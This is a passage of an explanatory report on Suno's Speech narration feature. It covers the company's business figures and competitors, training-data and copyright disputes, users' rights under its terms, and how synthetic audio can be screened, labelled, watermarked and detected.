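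The Daily Song Challenge gives people a prompt each day, such as turning a photo of a dog into a song or roasting a best friend, so they don't have to think of an idea. Suno saves every result to a calendar, much as language-learning apps record streaks. The calendar was probably meant to make song-making a habit, although Suno describes it only as a way to find old songs. The challenge is for songs, and Suno doesn't mention Speech in connection with it or with iMessage.

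Speech is only one side of Suno's work. The company also kept building for serious musicians during the same months. Studio 2.0 added synthesizers, audio effects and recording from a keyboard, and several later updates improved it.

### Users, subscribers and revenue

The latest public figures all date from before Speech:

| Date | Funding and valuation | Subscribers, revenue and use |
|---|---|---|
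| November 2025 | $250 million raised at $2.45 billion | 1 million subscribers, $200 million in annual revenue |
| February 2026 | | 2 million paid subscribers, $300 million in annual recurring revenue, over 100 million people had tried Suno |
| June 2026 | Over $400 million raised at $5.4 billion | |
| July 2026 | | 7 million songs a day |

Annual recurring revenue is what a company would earn in a year if its current subscriptions continued unchanged. The February figures come from a post by Shulman, reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno*. They work out to about $150 a year per subscriber, or $12.50 a month.

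The June valuation was 18 times the February revenue figure, and the November valuation was about 12 times the revenue reported then. Revenue probably grew between February and June, so the true June multiple was likely lower than 18. Even so, investors were paying for a much larger company than Suno was at the time. Shulman told Bloomberg that the money would let Suno "take some bigger swings", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno raises over $400 million, pushing valuation to $5.4 billion*. Suno then had around 200 employees and planned to increase that number by up to 70% by the end of the year.

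The figure of 100 million counts everyone who has ever used Suno, and the company does not publish how many still do. *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users* (Varvaris, 2026) reported that the leaked data contained more than 55 million unique email addresses, which gives an outside indication of the number of accounts. Many of those accounts may be inactive, and the data may be incomplete. Paying subscribers are only about 2% of the people who have tried Suno, or 4% of the leaked addresses.

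Suno has published no figures on Speech's users, tracks or repeat visits, so public evidence doesn't show whether the feature is widely used or barely used.

### Competition from voice companies and large platforms

ElevenLabs, by contrast, began with synthetic voices and added a music generator, Eleven Music, in August 2025, so it can generate both the voice and the music for a narrated story. It also sells its voices through other companies' products, such as Adobe Firefly. Businesses that need voiceovers make up much of the market for synthetic voices.

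Suno has mostly stayed out of that market. In March 2026, Shulman was turning down deals with advertising agencies, according to TBPN Digest's *We're a consumer entertainment company, not an AI lab* (2026). He was betting on a service for ordinary people because he did not want to compete with AI labs on scale and computing power. This may explain why Suno advertises Speech with bedtime stories and grocery lists rather than business uses such as training videos and podcast advertisements.

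Google is a harder competitor to avoid. In February 2026 it added its Lyria 3 music model to Gemini, its AI assistant. Bloomberg's *Google Gemini, Apple Add Music-Focused Generative AI Features* (2026) reported that the model makes 30-second tracks from text, photos or video, with or without lyrics. Google's research tool, NotebookLM, also has a popular speech feature called Audio Overviews, which turns uploaded documents into a conversation between two AI hosts (Google DeepMind, 2024). Combining a narrator and a soundtrack in Gemini would be a fairly small step for Google.

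Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Google would "outspend us seven days a week" and could probably catch up on models, so Suno had to compete on the product around the model. ByteDance is already close to Suno on models with Seed Audio 1.0.

Spotify, the largest music streaming service, is also moving toward letting listeners take part in making music. In May 2026 it announced a deal with Universal Music Group that will let subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs by some of the label's artists, Reuters reported. Those users start from music they already love. Suno can offer such music only where it has a license, but it can make spoken audio such as a bedtime story without using a famous song.

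### The case for Speech

The best argument for Speech is that it gives existing Suno users more reasons to open the app. A subscriber who makes songs for ten birthdays a year has time to cancel between them, while a parent who makes a story every week has a reason to use Suno 52 times a year. That parent already has the app and knows how to describe a style of music, so Suno doesn't have to find a new customer or teach a new skill.

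The feature may also have been fairly cheap to build if Suno developed it from its song models, which the company hasn't confirmed.

An early start would also bring useful data. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that much of Suno's advantage comes from data on which songs users prefer, which the company uses for research and to train its models. Speech could produce the same kind of data about narrators and soundtracks, such as whether people prefer a longer pause before a character hears a noise. Google could gather such data too, but only after releasing a similar product.

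Suno still has fairly little competition in spoken audio made for fun. NotebookLM explains documents, and ElevenLabs sells mainly to people who need a voice for a particular purpose. Neither is built around a parent and child making up a story together.

### Do people come back?

Suno expects users to "come for the gimmick, stay for the joy," meaning that the novelty of a funny song attracts them and the pleasure of making more keeps them. The available figures support the claim about attracting users more than the claim about keeping them.

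Billboard obtained a Suno pitch deck for investors and reported on it in November 2025. According to a later Billboard article that Radio X carried, about 25% of subscribers remained after 30 days. Weekly retention was 78% for subscribers and 39% for all users. The two subscriber figures are hard to reconcile, because permanently losing 22% of subscribers each week would still leave about 34% after 30 days (0.78^(30/7) ≈ 0.34). The weekly figure may count people who opened the app, and the monthly figure people who kept paying. Losing three-quarters of its subscribers in a month would make Suno depend heavily on new ones.

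Since then, engagement may have risen and cancellations may have fallen. Shulman told Bloomberg in June that they had, but Music Business Worldwide reports no numbers from him. Goldman found Suno "pretty awesome" but doubted that its audience was large enough for a $5.4 billion valuation or that it could become a daily habit like Spotify or ChatGPT.

The Sequoia Capital interviewer mentioned that OpenAI had just shut down Sora, its video generator. The shutdown is a mild warning that even a famous AI tool for making things can fail to last. It is weak evidence about Suno, though, because video costs far more to generate than audio and OpenAI had other priorities.

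Some uses of Speech probably stay appealing much longer than others. A friend's text about parking, read aloud over orchestral music, is funniest the first time. A meditation that helps someone sleep could be useful for months, though that person might replay the same track and have no reason to make another.

### Making spoken audio or only hearing it

On any given day, 90% of Suno's users create something, according to Shulman's interview with Sequoia Capital. Because people come to Suno to make songs, this figure is weak evidence of how many other people would like to, even if it is impressive for a rival to Spotify. It is weaker evidence still of interest in spoken audio.

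Shulman argues that billions of people love music but very few can make it, so a tool that lets them make songs gives them something new. Speech adds less to what people can do, because a parent can already read the fox story aloud without an app and stop to answer questions about the fox. Most parents can't play a piano part that follows the reading, so Speech is worth the trouble only if the music adds enough to the story.

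The synthetic voice also weakens the case for bedtime stories. Shulman said in the same interview that people become much more attached to a song when they hear themselves in it, and that a friend's voice moves a listener more than a "nondescript" one, even a very good one. By that reasoning, a child would rather hear a parent than a synthetic Scottish voice. The case would be much stronger if Suno extended Voices to Speech.

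Google, by contrast, seems to have designed NotebookLM for people who mainly want to listen. Users upload documents, click once, and spend the rest of their time listening. If most people want the same from stories and meditations, they will be happier with a library of recordings by good narrators than with a tool for making their own.

### Is prompting creative?

Many critics object to the word "creative" because, in their view, someone who types a short description has ordered a song that the software then makes. In *Suno brings its gen AI music gunk to iMessage*, Holt (2026) suggested that readers sing a silly song in a voice note instead. Goldman spent the week before the June funding round at a songwriting retreat in a French château, where about a dozen people had traveled a long way to work slowly on melodies and rhymes.

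Shulman made the dispute worse in an interview with the podcast 20VC, where he said that making music is "not really enjoyable" now because it takes so much time and practice. For many musicians, the practice is part of the enjoyment. He later told Billboard, "I really wish I had chosen different words" (Music In Africa, *Suno CEO revises comments on music creation, outlines AI platform plans*). In July 2026, Afifi-Sabet still called the remark a faux pas with serious ramifications in *It's not really enjoyable to make music now*.

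He answers critics partly by arguing that value doesn't depend on an audience. When Sequoia Capital asked him about "slop", a common insult for AI-generated content, he said he had made two songs with his five-year-old the day before. He admitted that almost nobody else would want to hear them, but said they meant a lot to him.

He also argues that good results need a person's guidance. His favorite example is Xania Monet, the stage name of a poet who used Suno to turn about a decade of her poems into songs. WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026) gives a more modest example. When Shulman and a colleague made their flute track in Cambridge, the flute line was promising but the percussion needed work. Listening to a draft, finding the fault and asking for something better is part of a music producer's job, though a user who accepts the first result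 does none of it.

Praise from artists is weaker evidence than it may seem, because some of them may not be free to give a frank opinion. Suno runs Spark, a program for independent artists, and Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026) reports that the program's terms require participants to promote Suno and never criticize it. Suno's blog also often profiles musicians who use the service, though they may not be in the program.

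The story about the five-year-old is a good answer to the charge that such songs are worthless, but a weaker answer to the charge that prompting isn't creative, because a family can treasure a song even if the software made nearly all the choices. With Speech, the user's creative contribution depends largely on who wrote the words. A parent who writes the fox story has already done the creative work, and Speech's role is closer to a performer's than an author's, but a parent who types only "a fox that cannot fall asleep" leaves the plot, the sentences and the piano part to Suno.

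## What was Suno's AI trained on, and who has rights in a Speech track?

Suno has not disclosed what it trained Speech on, or whether the model is related to v6, its family of partly licensed music models. Users keep their rights in a script they wrote, and paying users can probably sell the Speech tracks they download. But in the United States, the synthetic voice and the generated music probably have no copyright.

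### Suno's two training-data disclosures

California requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Suno has published two summaries but does not name Speech in either. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* covers its music and video models, including some that "enable voice renditions of text inputs". That phrase could refer to Speech or to singing a user's lyrics. The sources include users' content and activity, licensed content, and synthetic data. Suno reports over 100 million music files and does not mention spoken recordings.

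Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)* covers its text-to-speech models and gives Bark as the example. Suno trained these models on millions of audio files from the open internet and says it respected paywalls and passwords. The page was online by June 2026, so Suno probably didn't write it with Speech in mind.

The difference matters because Speech would have learned from licensed music and users' content under the first, but from recordings that Suno collected from other people's websites under the second.

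Songs contain some spoken passages, but probably too few to teach a model to read a long story. Suno could have got more speech by buying recordings of narrators, reusing Bark's training data, or generating it with another model, as *AudioChat* did. Brody's launch post doesn't mention training data, so these are all guesses.

### v6 and its licenses

Warner Music Group was one of three major record companies that sued Suno in June 2024. It settled in November 2025 and became a licensing partner, and Suno promised new, licensed models for 2026. BMG signed an agreement with Suno in August 2026, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*. Believe, which owns the music distributor TuneCore, followed on September 8, a day before v6 came out.

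Brody said that Suno trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from its earlier models, with nothing from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*, 2026). Reports differ on whether the training data included BMG's recordings. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* reports that it did, but Axios reported that v6 was trained on Warner's music and user data, and that Suno was only then adding music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists.

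Suno told Music Business Worldwide that by "user data" it meant preferences, such as which of two versions of a song a user liked better, and not audio that users had uploaded. But its California disclosure also lists users' content, and compares the volume of data to the number of songs its service has generated. These statements can both be true if v6 was trained partly on songs that older Suno models generated, because those aren't uploads.

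Training on such songs would weaken the claim that v6 is a clean start, since the older models learned from unlicensed recordings. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports the labels' argument that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, which may refer to this kind of training.

Believe and TuneCore artists can opt in to let Suno add their music to its models. Separately, *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) describes future products built around individual artists, who can choose to take part and get paid. It does not explain how they would sign up, or whether Warner and BMG artists had a choice about training.

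Suno's agreements include revenue sharing. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* reports that the labels receive money as soon as v6 launches, but artists receive it only when a later product arrives. Warner and BMG have both promised to compensate artists and songwriters, but neither has disclosed how much, according to MusicRadar.

Suno also announced that it would retire all its earlier music models as v6 rolled out. Users keep their old songs and can still remix them, but only with the new models. Speech came out three weeks later, so it seems unlikely that Suno built it on a model it was about to retire.

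That makes a link with v6 plausible, but it doesn't show that the v6 licenses cover Speech. The contracts are private, and a license to train a song generator may not extend to narrated stories. Even if it does, Warner's catalog would mainly have trained the model to generate background music, such as the piano. For the narrator's voice, the relevant licenses are with people who speak for a living, and Suno has announced none.

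### The leaked code and the podcasts

On July 15, 2026, a news site published details of source code that a hacker had taken from Suno. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* dates the code to about 2023 and 2024 and gives the size of several collections:

| Source | Hours of audio |
|---|---|
| YouTube Music (two collections) | 266,041 |
| Pond5, a stock library | 62,117 |
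| International Music Score Library Project | 19,514 |
| Genius, a lyrics site | 17,615 |
| Deezer, a streaming service | 12,287 |
| Jamendo, Freesound and MuseScore | 4,239 |

Together these come to about 382,000 hours, or 44 years of continuous listening, though some recordings may appear more than once.

The leak also covers podcasts, which are its most interesting part for Speech. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* reports that Suno used a directory called PodcastIndex to compile a list of about 420,000 podcasts, each with at least five half-hour episodes, and tried to download about a million hours of audio. Five half-hour episodes from every show would come to 1.05 million hours, so Suno may have planned to take five from each. The podcast audio it sought was more than two and a half times as long as all the music in the table.

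It is unclear whether Speech was trained on podcasts, although many start with a host talking over theme music, which is close to what Speech produces. The code is at least two years older than Speech, and Suno had other uses for podcasts, which are mostly recorded speech. It was developing Bark in 2023, and song generators such as YuE can benefit from speech too. The reports describe an attempt to download the podcasts but do not establish how many hours Suno obtained or used.

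Suno's spokesperson told 404 Media that the company had trained its models on "publicly available music files" from the open internet, as it had already said publicly. The spokesperson added that the breach mainly involved code that Suno no longer uses. The quoted statement doesn't mention podcasts.

Suno had told a court that it respected paywalls, but Music Business Worldwide points out that Deezer and Pond5 both charge for access. 404 Media could not tell from the files exactly how Suno had obtained the material from those services.

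### Universal and Sony against Suno

Universal and Sony are still suing Suno in federal court in Massachusetts. The main question is whether training on their recordings was fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much was copied, and the effect on the original's market.

Suno admits that it trained its models on millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube with a downloading tool called YT-DLP, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). It argues that any copying happened in a back-end process that the public never sees, and that the purpose was to make a new product. It also accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

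The labels' argument about the market rests partly on "market dilution", the theory that large numbers of AI songs can reduce the value of human recordings even if no AI song copies any particular one. If a court accepts this theory, Suno could lose on market effect without the labels having to identify a copied melody.

In a second claim, the labels accuse Suno of bypassing the "rolling cipher" that YouTube uses to protect its audio. Fair use may not be a defense to this claim, because Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits bypassing some kinds of technical protection, whatever the person then does with the copy. Suno disputes that the labels have standing to bring the claim and that the cipher is a kind of protection the section covers.

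The first suit covers 560 recordings. The labels wanted to add tens of thousands more that they had identified in Suno's training data, but Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV said that those belonged in a parallel case. They filed one on September 18, 2026, as described in PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). It covers 60,202 recordings. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work in a case of willful infringement, so if Suno lost on all of them, the total could be anywhere from

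60,202 × $750 ≈ $45 million

to

60,202 × $150,000 ≈ $9 billion

The upper figure is well above Suno's valuation, but courts rarely award the maximum on so many works.

The judge is unlikely to rule on fair use before the second half of 2027, because the motions that could decide the first case are due by June 22, 2027. He set that deadline on October 30. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno asked him the same day to put the second case on hold until he rules on fair use in the first.

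Other organizations have sued Suno over training. Jamendo, a licensing platform in Luxembourg, alleges that Suno used about 55,600 tracks that Jamendo had licensed only for non-commercial academic work, and wants at least €17.8 million. The music publisher Round Hill sued both Suno and Bright Data, a company whose proxy servers Suno apparently used to scrape YouTube. SOCAN, which represents songwriters and music publishers in Canada, filed a claim there in September.

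None of these suits is about Speech, which came out two weeks after the labels filed their second one, but they could still affect it. If Suno wins on fair use, it will have a good argument for training on podcasts as well. But a court would have to assess the effect on the market separately, because a synthetic narrator competes with audiobook readers and podcast hosts rather than with record labels.

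### The cases in Germany and Denmark

European Union law has no general fair use rule. Its nearest equivalent, an exception for text and data mining, lets companies copy lawfully accessible works to analyze them, unless the owner has opted out. AI developers argue that training is this kind of analysis because a model learns patterns and does not store the works.

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters in Germany, disagrees. It argues that a model that can reproduce a song contains a copy of it, and that the exception doesn't cover that copy. GEMA won with this argument against OpenAI in November 2025, in a Munich Regional Court case about song lyrics.

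GEMA had sued Suno in the same court in January 2025 over generated songs that closely resembled well-known ones. Suno lost on July 31, 2026. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) calls the result a landmark, but the ruling came from a court of first instance, so it may not be final. GEMA's Danish counterpart, Koda, sued Suno in Copenhagen in November 2025.

The two European cases are about compositions, while Universal and Sony are suing over recordings. Neither kind of claim directly protects a narrator who reads someone else's words.

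### What narrators can claim

The copyright in a narrator's recording often belongs to the publisher or podcast company that paid for it. The voice itself has no copyright. Under US law, the copyright in a sound recording does not extend to a new recording that merely imitates its sounds. The copyright owner of an audiobook can therefore object if a company copies the file to train a model, but nobody has a copyright claim just because the finished model sounds like the narrator.

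Record labels face the same limit when an AI singer resembles one of their artists, which is one reason their suits focus on training. But they have two advantages over most podcasters. US copyright owners can generally claim damages of up to $150,000 per work only if they registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publishing it. Labels routinely register in time, but podcasters seldom do. Podcasters also usually publish through open feeds designed for downloading, so they would struggle to argue that Suno had bypassed any protection.

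A narrator's own claim depends mainly on the right of publicity, which limits the commercial use of a person's identity and varies by state. New York's version covers the use of a person's voice in advertising or trade without written consent.

*Lehrman v. Lovo* shows how the two kinds of law differ. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded short scripts for clients they found on the freelance site Fiverr. They say the clients told Lehrman that the recordings were for academic research, and told Sage that they were test scripts for radio ads. The actors later discovered that Lovo, a text-to-speech company, was selling synthetic versions of their voices under other names.

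In July 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that the actors could pursue Lovo under New York's publicity and consumer-protection laws and for breach of contract. He dismissed their federal trademark claims. He also dismissed their copyright claim over the synthetic voices, because an imitation does not infringe a recording, and their claim over training, because the complaint did not explain clearly enough how the training had infringed. He let Sage continue with a claim over the use of her actual recordings. The judge considered only whether the claims were legally sound, not whether the actors' account was true.

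The next month, a German court went further and ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to the actor who dubs Bruce Willis in German, for using an AI imitation of the actor's voice in two videos. In Germany, general personality rights protect a recognizable voice.

Both cases involved identifiable people. If Suno instead trained Speech on recordings of 100,000 podcast hosts, and its low Scottish narrator resembled none of them in particular, each host would have a weak publicity claim because listeners wouldn't recognize anyone. The owners of the recordings could still sue over the copying, and Suno would presumably plead fair use. If the narrator sounded unmistakably like one host, that host would have a much stronger publicity claim, even if Suno had never used their recordings.

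No narrator appears to have sued Suno over Speech. In the closest existing case, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed a proposed class action on September 1, 2026, alleging that Suno had commercially exploited their names and likenesses.

### Downloads and commercial use under Suno's terms

Suno's current terms of service took effect on September 3, 2026, four weeks before Speech was released. They apply to "Output", which presumably includes Speech tracks. The pages on download limits mention only songs and music, so the numbers below may not apply to Speech in the same way.

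| Plan | Monthly price | Downloads | Commercial use | Does Suno assign its rights to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 7 in total | No | No |
| Pro | $10 | 20 a month | Yes, for downloaded tracks | Yes |
| Premier | $30 | 60 a month | Yes, for downloaded tracks | Yes |
| Platinum | $120 | 120 a month | Yes, for downloaded tracks | Unclear |

The prices and the Platinum details come from Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights*, a lawyer's guide. Platinum subscribers' rights are unclear because the clause that assigns rights names only Pro and Premier. The seven free downloads are a lifetime allowance, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, and can't be used commercially.

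On any plan, users can play their tracks on Suno and share them by link. A parent with a free account could send the fox story to a grandparent, but could not use it in a podcast with advertisements. On Pro, a parent saving a new story every night would run out of downloads on the 20th and have to buy more. If Speech tracks follow the rules for songs, downloading the same track twice counts as one download, which also includes its stems.

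Suno says its download limits are meant to stop people from mass-exporting music. It first announced limits on free downloads when it reached a settlement and licensing deal with Warner, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno brings its voice clone tool to iOS and Android*. Users may not get around the limits by recording the playback or by stream ripping, a practice the labels accuse Suno of.

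For Pro and Premier subscribers, Suno assigns "all of its right, title and interest" in Output that it owns, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*. This may not amount to full ownership, because Suno can transfer only the rights it has and does not promise that a track has any copyright. Commercial rights in a properly downloaded track continue after the subscription ends, so Terms.Law advises subscribers to download, before canceling, anything they plan to release.

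Users also give Suno broad rights to what they submit. They keep ownership, but Suno may use the material to operate, promote and improve its products, including its AI models. A parent who types in an unpublished children's book still owns the book, though Suno could use the text for training. A writer with a publisher should probably check the publishing contract before submitting any text.

Suno does not appear to offer subscribers any protection if someone sues over a track. Its terms limit its liability to the greater of $100 or the last six months' payments. A Pro subscriber who pays monthly pays $60 over six months, so the limit is $100.

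### A human script with a generated voice

US copyright protects works by human authors. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control to be the author of what an AI model generates. But people who put in their own writing keep the copyright in any part of it that remains recognizable in the result.

When a parent writes a story for Speech to read over piano music, the story has copyright from the moment the parent writes it down, and the synthetic reading doesn't remove that copyright. The parent's description of the voice and the piano is only a prompt, so it probably doesn't make the parent the author of the reading or the music.

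| What the parent supplies | Probably protected in the US | Probably not protected |
|---|---|---|
| The full story | The words | The reading and the piano |
| A generated story with substantial rewriting | The parent's own changes | The remaining text, the reading and the piano |
| "A fox that cannot fall asleep" | Nothing | The story, the reading and the piano |

For songs, Suno similarly says in *What if I have a free plan but wrote my own lyrics?* that users own the lyrics they write, whatever their plan.

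If a stranger copied the whole track in the first row, the parent could object because the copy would contain the story. If the stranger used software to extract only the piano, the parent would probably have no copyright claim. A parent who added their own recorded piano part would have rights in that performance, and a parent who substantially cut and rearranged the track might have rights in the arrangement.

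British law may be more generous. According to Terms.Law, it gives copyright in some computer-generated works to the person who made the arrangements needed to create them, though nobody has tested this on modern AI music.

Users also need permission for words they didn't write. A parent who pastes a picture book into Speech gains no rights to the book, and selling the track would probably infringe the author's copyright. Brody mentions dramatic readings of friends' texts, and although many messages are too short for copyright, a friend who sends one that is long and original enough owns the words.

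## How can Speech tracks be screened, labelled and detected?

Suno bans deceptive audio, blocks some prompts and attaches a signed label to songs that users download, though the label is easy to remove. The ban covers everything on its service, but Suno has not confirmed that the prompt checks or the label work on Speech.

### When a song generator speaks

Listeners expect song lyrics to be made up, but they rely on spoken audio for news, instructions and messages from people they know. Few people would drink tap water because they heard in a song that it was safe again, but they might if they heard the same announcement in a calm voice over a news theme.

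Speech is better suited to making a fake news bulletin or a podcast with bad health advice than a fake emergency message from a relative. The bulletin and the podcast need a confident voice and suitable music, which Speech supplies. Neither has to imitate a real person, because most listeners don't know what the newsreader or the doctor should sound like. The emergency message needs the relative's voice, and the background music would reveal that it was fake unless the sender first removed the music with stem separation software.

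As far as Brody describes it, Speech users can only describe a voice, not upload a recording of one, although the ambiguous remark about "voice notes" leaves some doubt. A description such as "a hoarse Scottish woman in her sixties" might produce a voice that sounds like a particular person's, but the user would have to generate many tracks and judge the likeness by ear. So for now, false information from an invented speaker is probably a bigger risk than an imitation of a particular person.

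### Checks on text and uploads

Suno checks the text of a song before generating it. Suno says it may block songs that contain the names of well-known people, trademarked or defamatory terms, or a lot of profanity, though some get through. *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (Shulman, 2026) describes a gentler method for prompts that name an artist, in which Suno removes the name and steers the request toward a description of the musical style.

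Speech probably uses similar filters, since it also starts from text and Suno already has them. But they would work less well for narration. A filter on famous names could block a child's school project about Marie Curie. False announcements such as "The water is safe to drink again" could get through because they contain no words to flag. Checking that sentence would require information about which town the speaker means and what its water company said that day. Even if the sentence were false, it might be a line from a radio play rather than an attempt to deceive.

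Suno's checks on uploads matter less for Speech. Since 2024, Suno has used Audible Magic's technology to identify existing recordings that users upload, according to its announcement *Ensuring Content Integrity*. It also works with the lyrics company Musixmatch and others to screen uploaded audio and lyrics. If Speech accepts only text, there is no audio to check, and a lyrics database is unlikely to match text from a picture book or a news article.

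Suno's rules apply to Speech. Shulman writes that Suno prohibits "deceptive audio presented as authentic" and the use of someone's voice without permission. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban, and Suno may refer serious cases to the authorities. Suno's *Safety Center* also lists deliberately misleading content as a violation and points users to a report button on each clip.

Reports work only if someone who recognizes the deception hears the track on Suno. By default, only people with the link can hear a new song. If Speech works the same way, someone could send a false bulletin straight to a family group chat, where most listeners may never have used Suno.

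### The Voices check

Voices, Suno's feature for singing with one's own voice, has stronger protection against impersonation because it accepts recordings. A user records or uploads between 15 seconds and four minutes of audio and selects up to two minutes of it. If the recording contains music, Suno separates the voice from it.

The user must then read a short phrase aloud. Suno's software checks that the words are right and that the speaker is the person in the first recording. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v5.5 AI model with voice capture and personalization features* reports that the phrase is random, so an impostor can't simply look for an old recording of a celebrity saying it. The user must also be an adult and tick the box about rights. Voices is not available everywhere. By default, only the account holder can use the voice.

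The random phrase stops someone who has only a clip of a colleague singing at a party. It may not stop someone who also has another company's voice-cloning tool, because the tool could say the phrase in the colleague's voice. Suno does not say whether its software can tell a live speaker from a synthetic one.

None of this currently protects against misuse of Speech, since Suno offers Voices only for songs. If Suno extended Voices to Speech, the check would become much more important, because scammers could use a cloned speaking voice to impersonate someone and ask their relatives for money.

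### How a signed label works

In August 2026, Suno began adding content credentials to downloaded songs. These are signed records of where a file came from that follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) presents them as a way to tell recordings of real events from AI-generated ones and show how far someone has altered a recording with AI.

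The label depends on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from data, and changing even one sample of the audio almost certainly produces a different hash. The process has four steps:

1. The generator writes a few statements about the file, such as when it was made and with which system.
2. It calculates hashes of the statements and of the audio, and lists them in a "claim".
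3. It signs the claim with a secret key and puts everything in the file.
4. A checking program recalculates the hashes, verifies the signature with a matching public key, and looks up the signer on a list of trusted organizations.

C2PA maintains such lists for signers and also for the services that certify the time of signing, as C2PA (2025) explains.

In *Sunoで作った曲に付く「AI生成証明書」を開けて試してみた*, 松尾 (2026) downloaded a v6 song as an MP3 and a WAV and examined both files. The label was near the beginning of the MP3, between the cover art and the sound, and at the very end of the WAV. It took up less than 14 kilobytes, about a quarter of one percent of a 5.7-megabyte MP3. Suno's checking page found the label in both files and displayed five details: an identifier, the time of creation, the company, the system and the version.

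松尾 judged the label well built but surprisingly easy to remove. This is more a limit of the method than a mistake by Suno, because the signature makes changes to the label detectable but can't prevent people from deleting it.

Nobody appears to have published the same test on a Speech track. Suno describes the labels as a way to identify "songs generated on Suno", which may or may not include narration. Someone who plays a track from a shared link has no downloaded file to inspect, and songs downloaded before Suno introduced the labels don't have them. A track without a label could therefore be a human recording, an old Suno song, the output of another tool, or a new Suno track whose label someone has removed.

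OpenAI warns that a valid label doesn't guarantee that content is accurate or presented in the correct context. A fox story and a false water announcement could both have valid labels.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is part of the sound itself. In a simple version, the software creates a secret sequence *w* of plus and minus ones, one for each sample, and adds it very quietly to the original sound *x*:

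y = x + α × w

To find the watermark, a detector multiplies each sample of *y* by the matching number in *w* and averages the products. The watermark contributes exactly α to this average, and the original sound adds a random amount, typically about σ / √N, where σ is the average strength of the sound and N is the number of samples.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and α is 0.001, which makes the watermark 40 decibels quieter than the track. The 40-second fox story has 1.92 million samples, so the random part is about 0.00007 and the watermark is 14 times as large. If someone trims the story to one second, the watermark is only 2.2 times as large as the random part, a level that about one in 70 unmarked clips would reach by chance. Trimming also shifts the samples, so the detector has to try many starting points.

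Compression weakens a watermark because formats such as MP3 discard sounds that people are unlikely to notice, and a watermark is meant to be hard to notice. Even if compression removed half of the watermark, the rest would still be seven times as large as the random part over 40 seconds. Recording the track from a loudspeaker with a phone does more damage. The room adds echo and noise, and if the phone's clock runs 0.01% fast, the watermark's sequence is 192 samples out of place after 40 seconds. Modern watermarks use neural networks trained on damaged audio to cope with such changes.

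A fingerprint is a compact summary of a track's sound, which the company stores without adding anything to the track. A streaming service can later compare an upload with the stored fingerprints.

| Change to the track | Signed label | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | Lost, or no longer matches the audio | Usually survives in longer clips | Usually survives in longer clips |
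| New compression | Lost, or no longer matches the audio | Weaker | Usually survives |
| Re-recording from a loudspeaker | Lost | May be unreadable | May survive if there is little noise |
| Removing the music | Lost, or no longer matches the audio | May be damaged | May no longer match |

These are general expectations, not test results for Suno. An editing program that supports C2PA can add a new signed record of a cut instead of breaking the old label.

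Shulman wrote in August that Suno would adopt watermarking and fingerprinting "in the coming weeks" and described its new tools as durable and resistant to tampering. Suno has not published a test of either technique or mentioned Speech in connection with them. OpenAI's public checker already looks for both C2PA labels and SynthID, a watermark from Google, in audio and images made with OpenAI's tools.

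### Does music make synthetic speech harder to detect?

Without a label or watermark, a detector has to find traces the generator left by accident. Music can hide faint traces in the voice, but it can also help detection, because in a jointly generated track the music is synthetic too and the same decoder may have left traces in both.

Research on songs supports the second possibility. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), Afchar and colleagues at Deezer trained a detector on real music and on copies that had passed through neural codecs. It was 99.8% accurate, but they warned that such a detector could fail on edited audio and unfamiliar generators. In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), Afchar and colleagues traced some of the signs of AI generation to the decoder, which leaves small, regular peaks at certain frequencies. A simple detector using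 those peaks was over 99% accurate, including on songs from Suno. If Speech uses a similar decoder, the same method might work on it.

Detectors built for speech seem to have more trouble. In *SingFake* (2024), Zang and colleagues found that speech detectors did much worse on songs with AI-generated singing, but improved substantially when retrained on songs. Singing itself differs from speech, so background music may explain only part of the problem.

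Laboratory tests also tend to overstate how well detectors work. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors' scores for ranking fake recordings above real ones were 48% lower on this audio than on older test sets. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of music, and none of these studies tested a narrator over a jointly generated soundtrack. It is therefore unclear whether the background music in a Speech track hides more evidence of AI generation than it adds.

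Even a good detector can wrongly flag many human recordings. Suppose a podcast service receives 10,000 episodes, of which 100 have a synthetic narrator, and its detector misclassifies 2% of each kind. It catches 98 of the synthetic episodes but flags 198 human ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged episodes are human. A service could reasonably use such a detector to choose episodes for review, but not to delete them automatically.

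### Disclosure rules at the end of 2026

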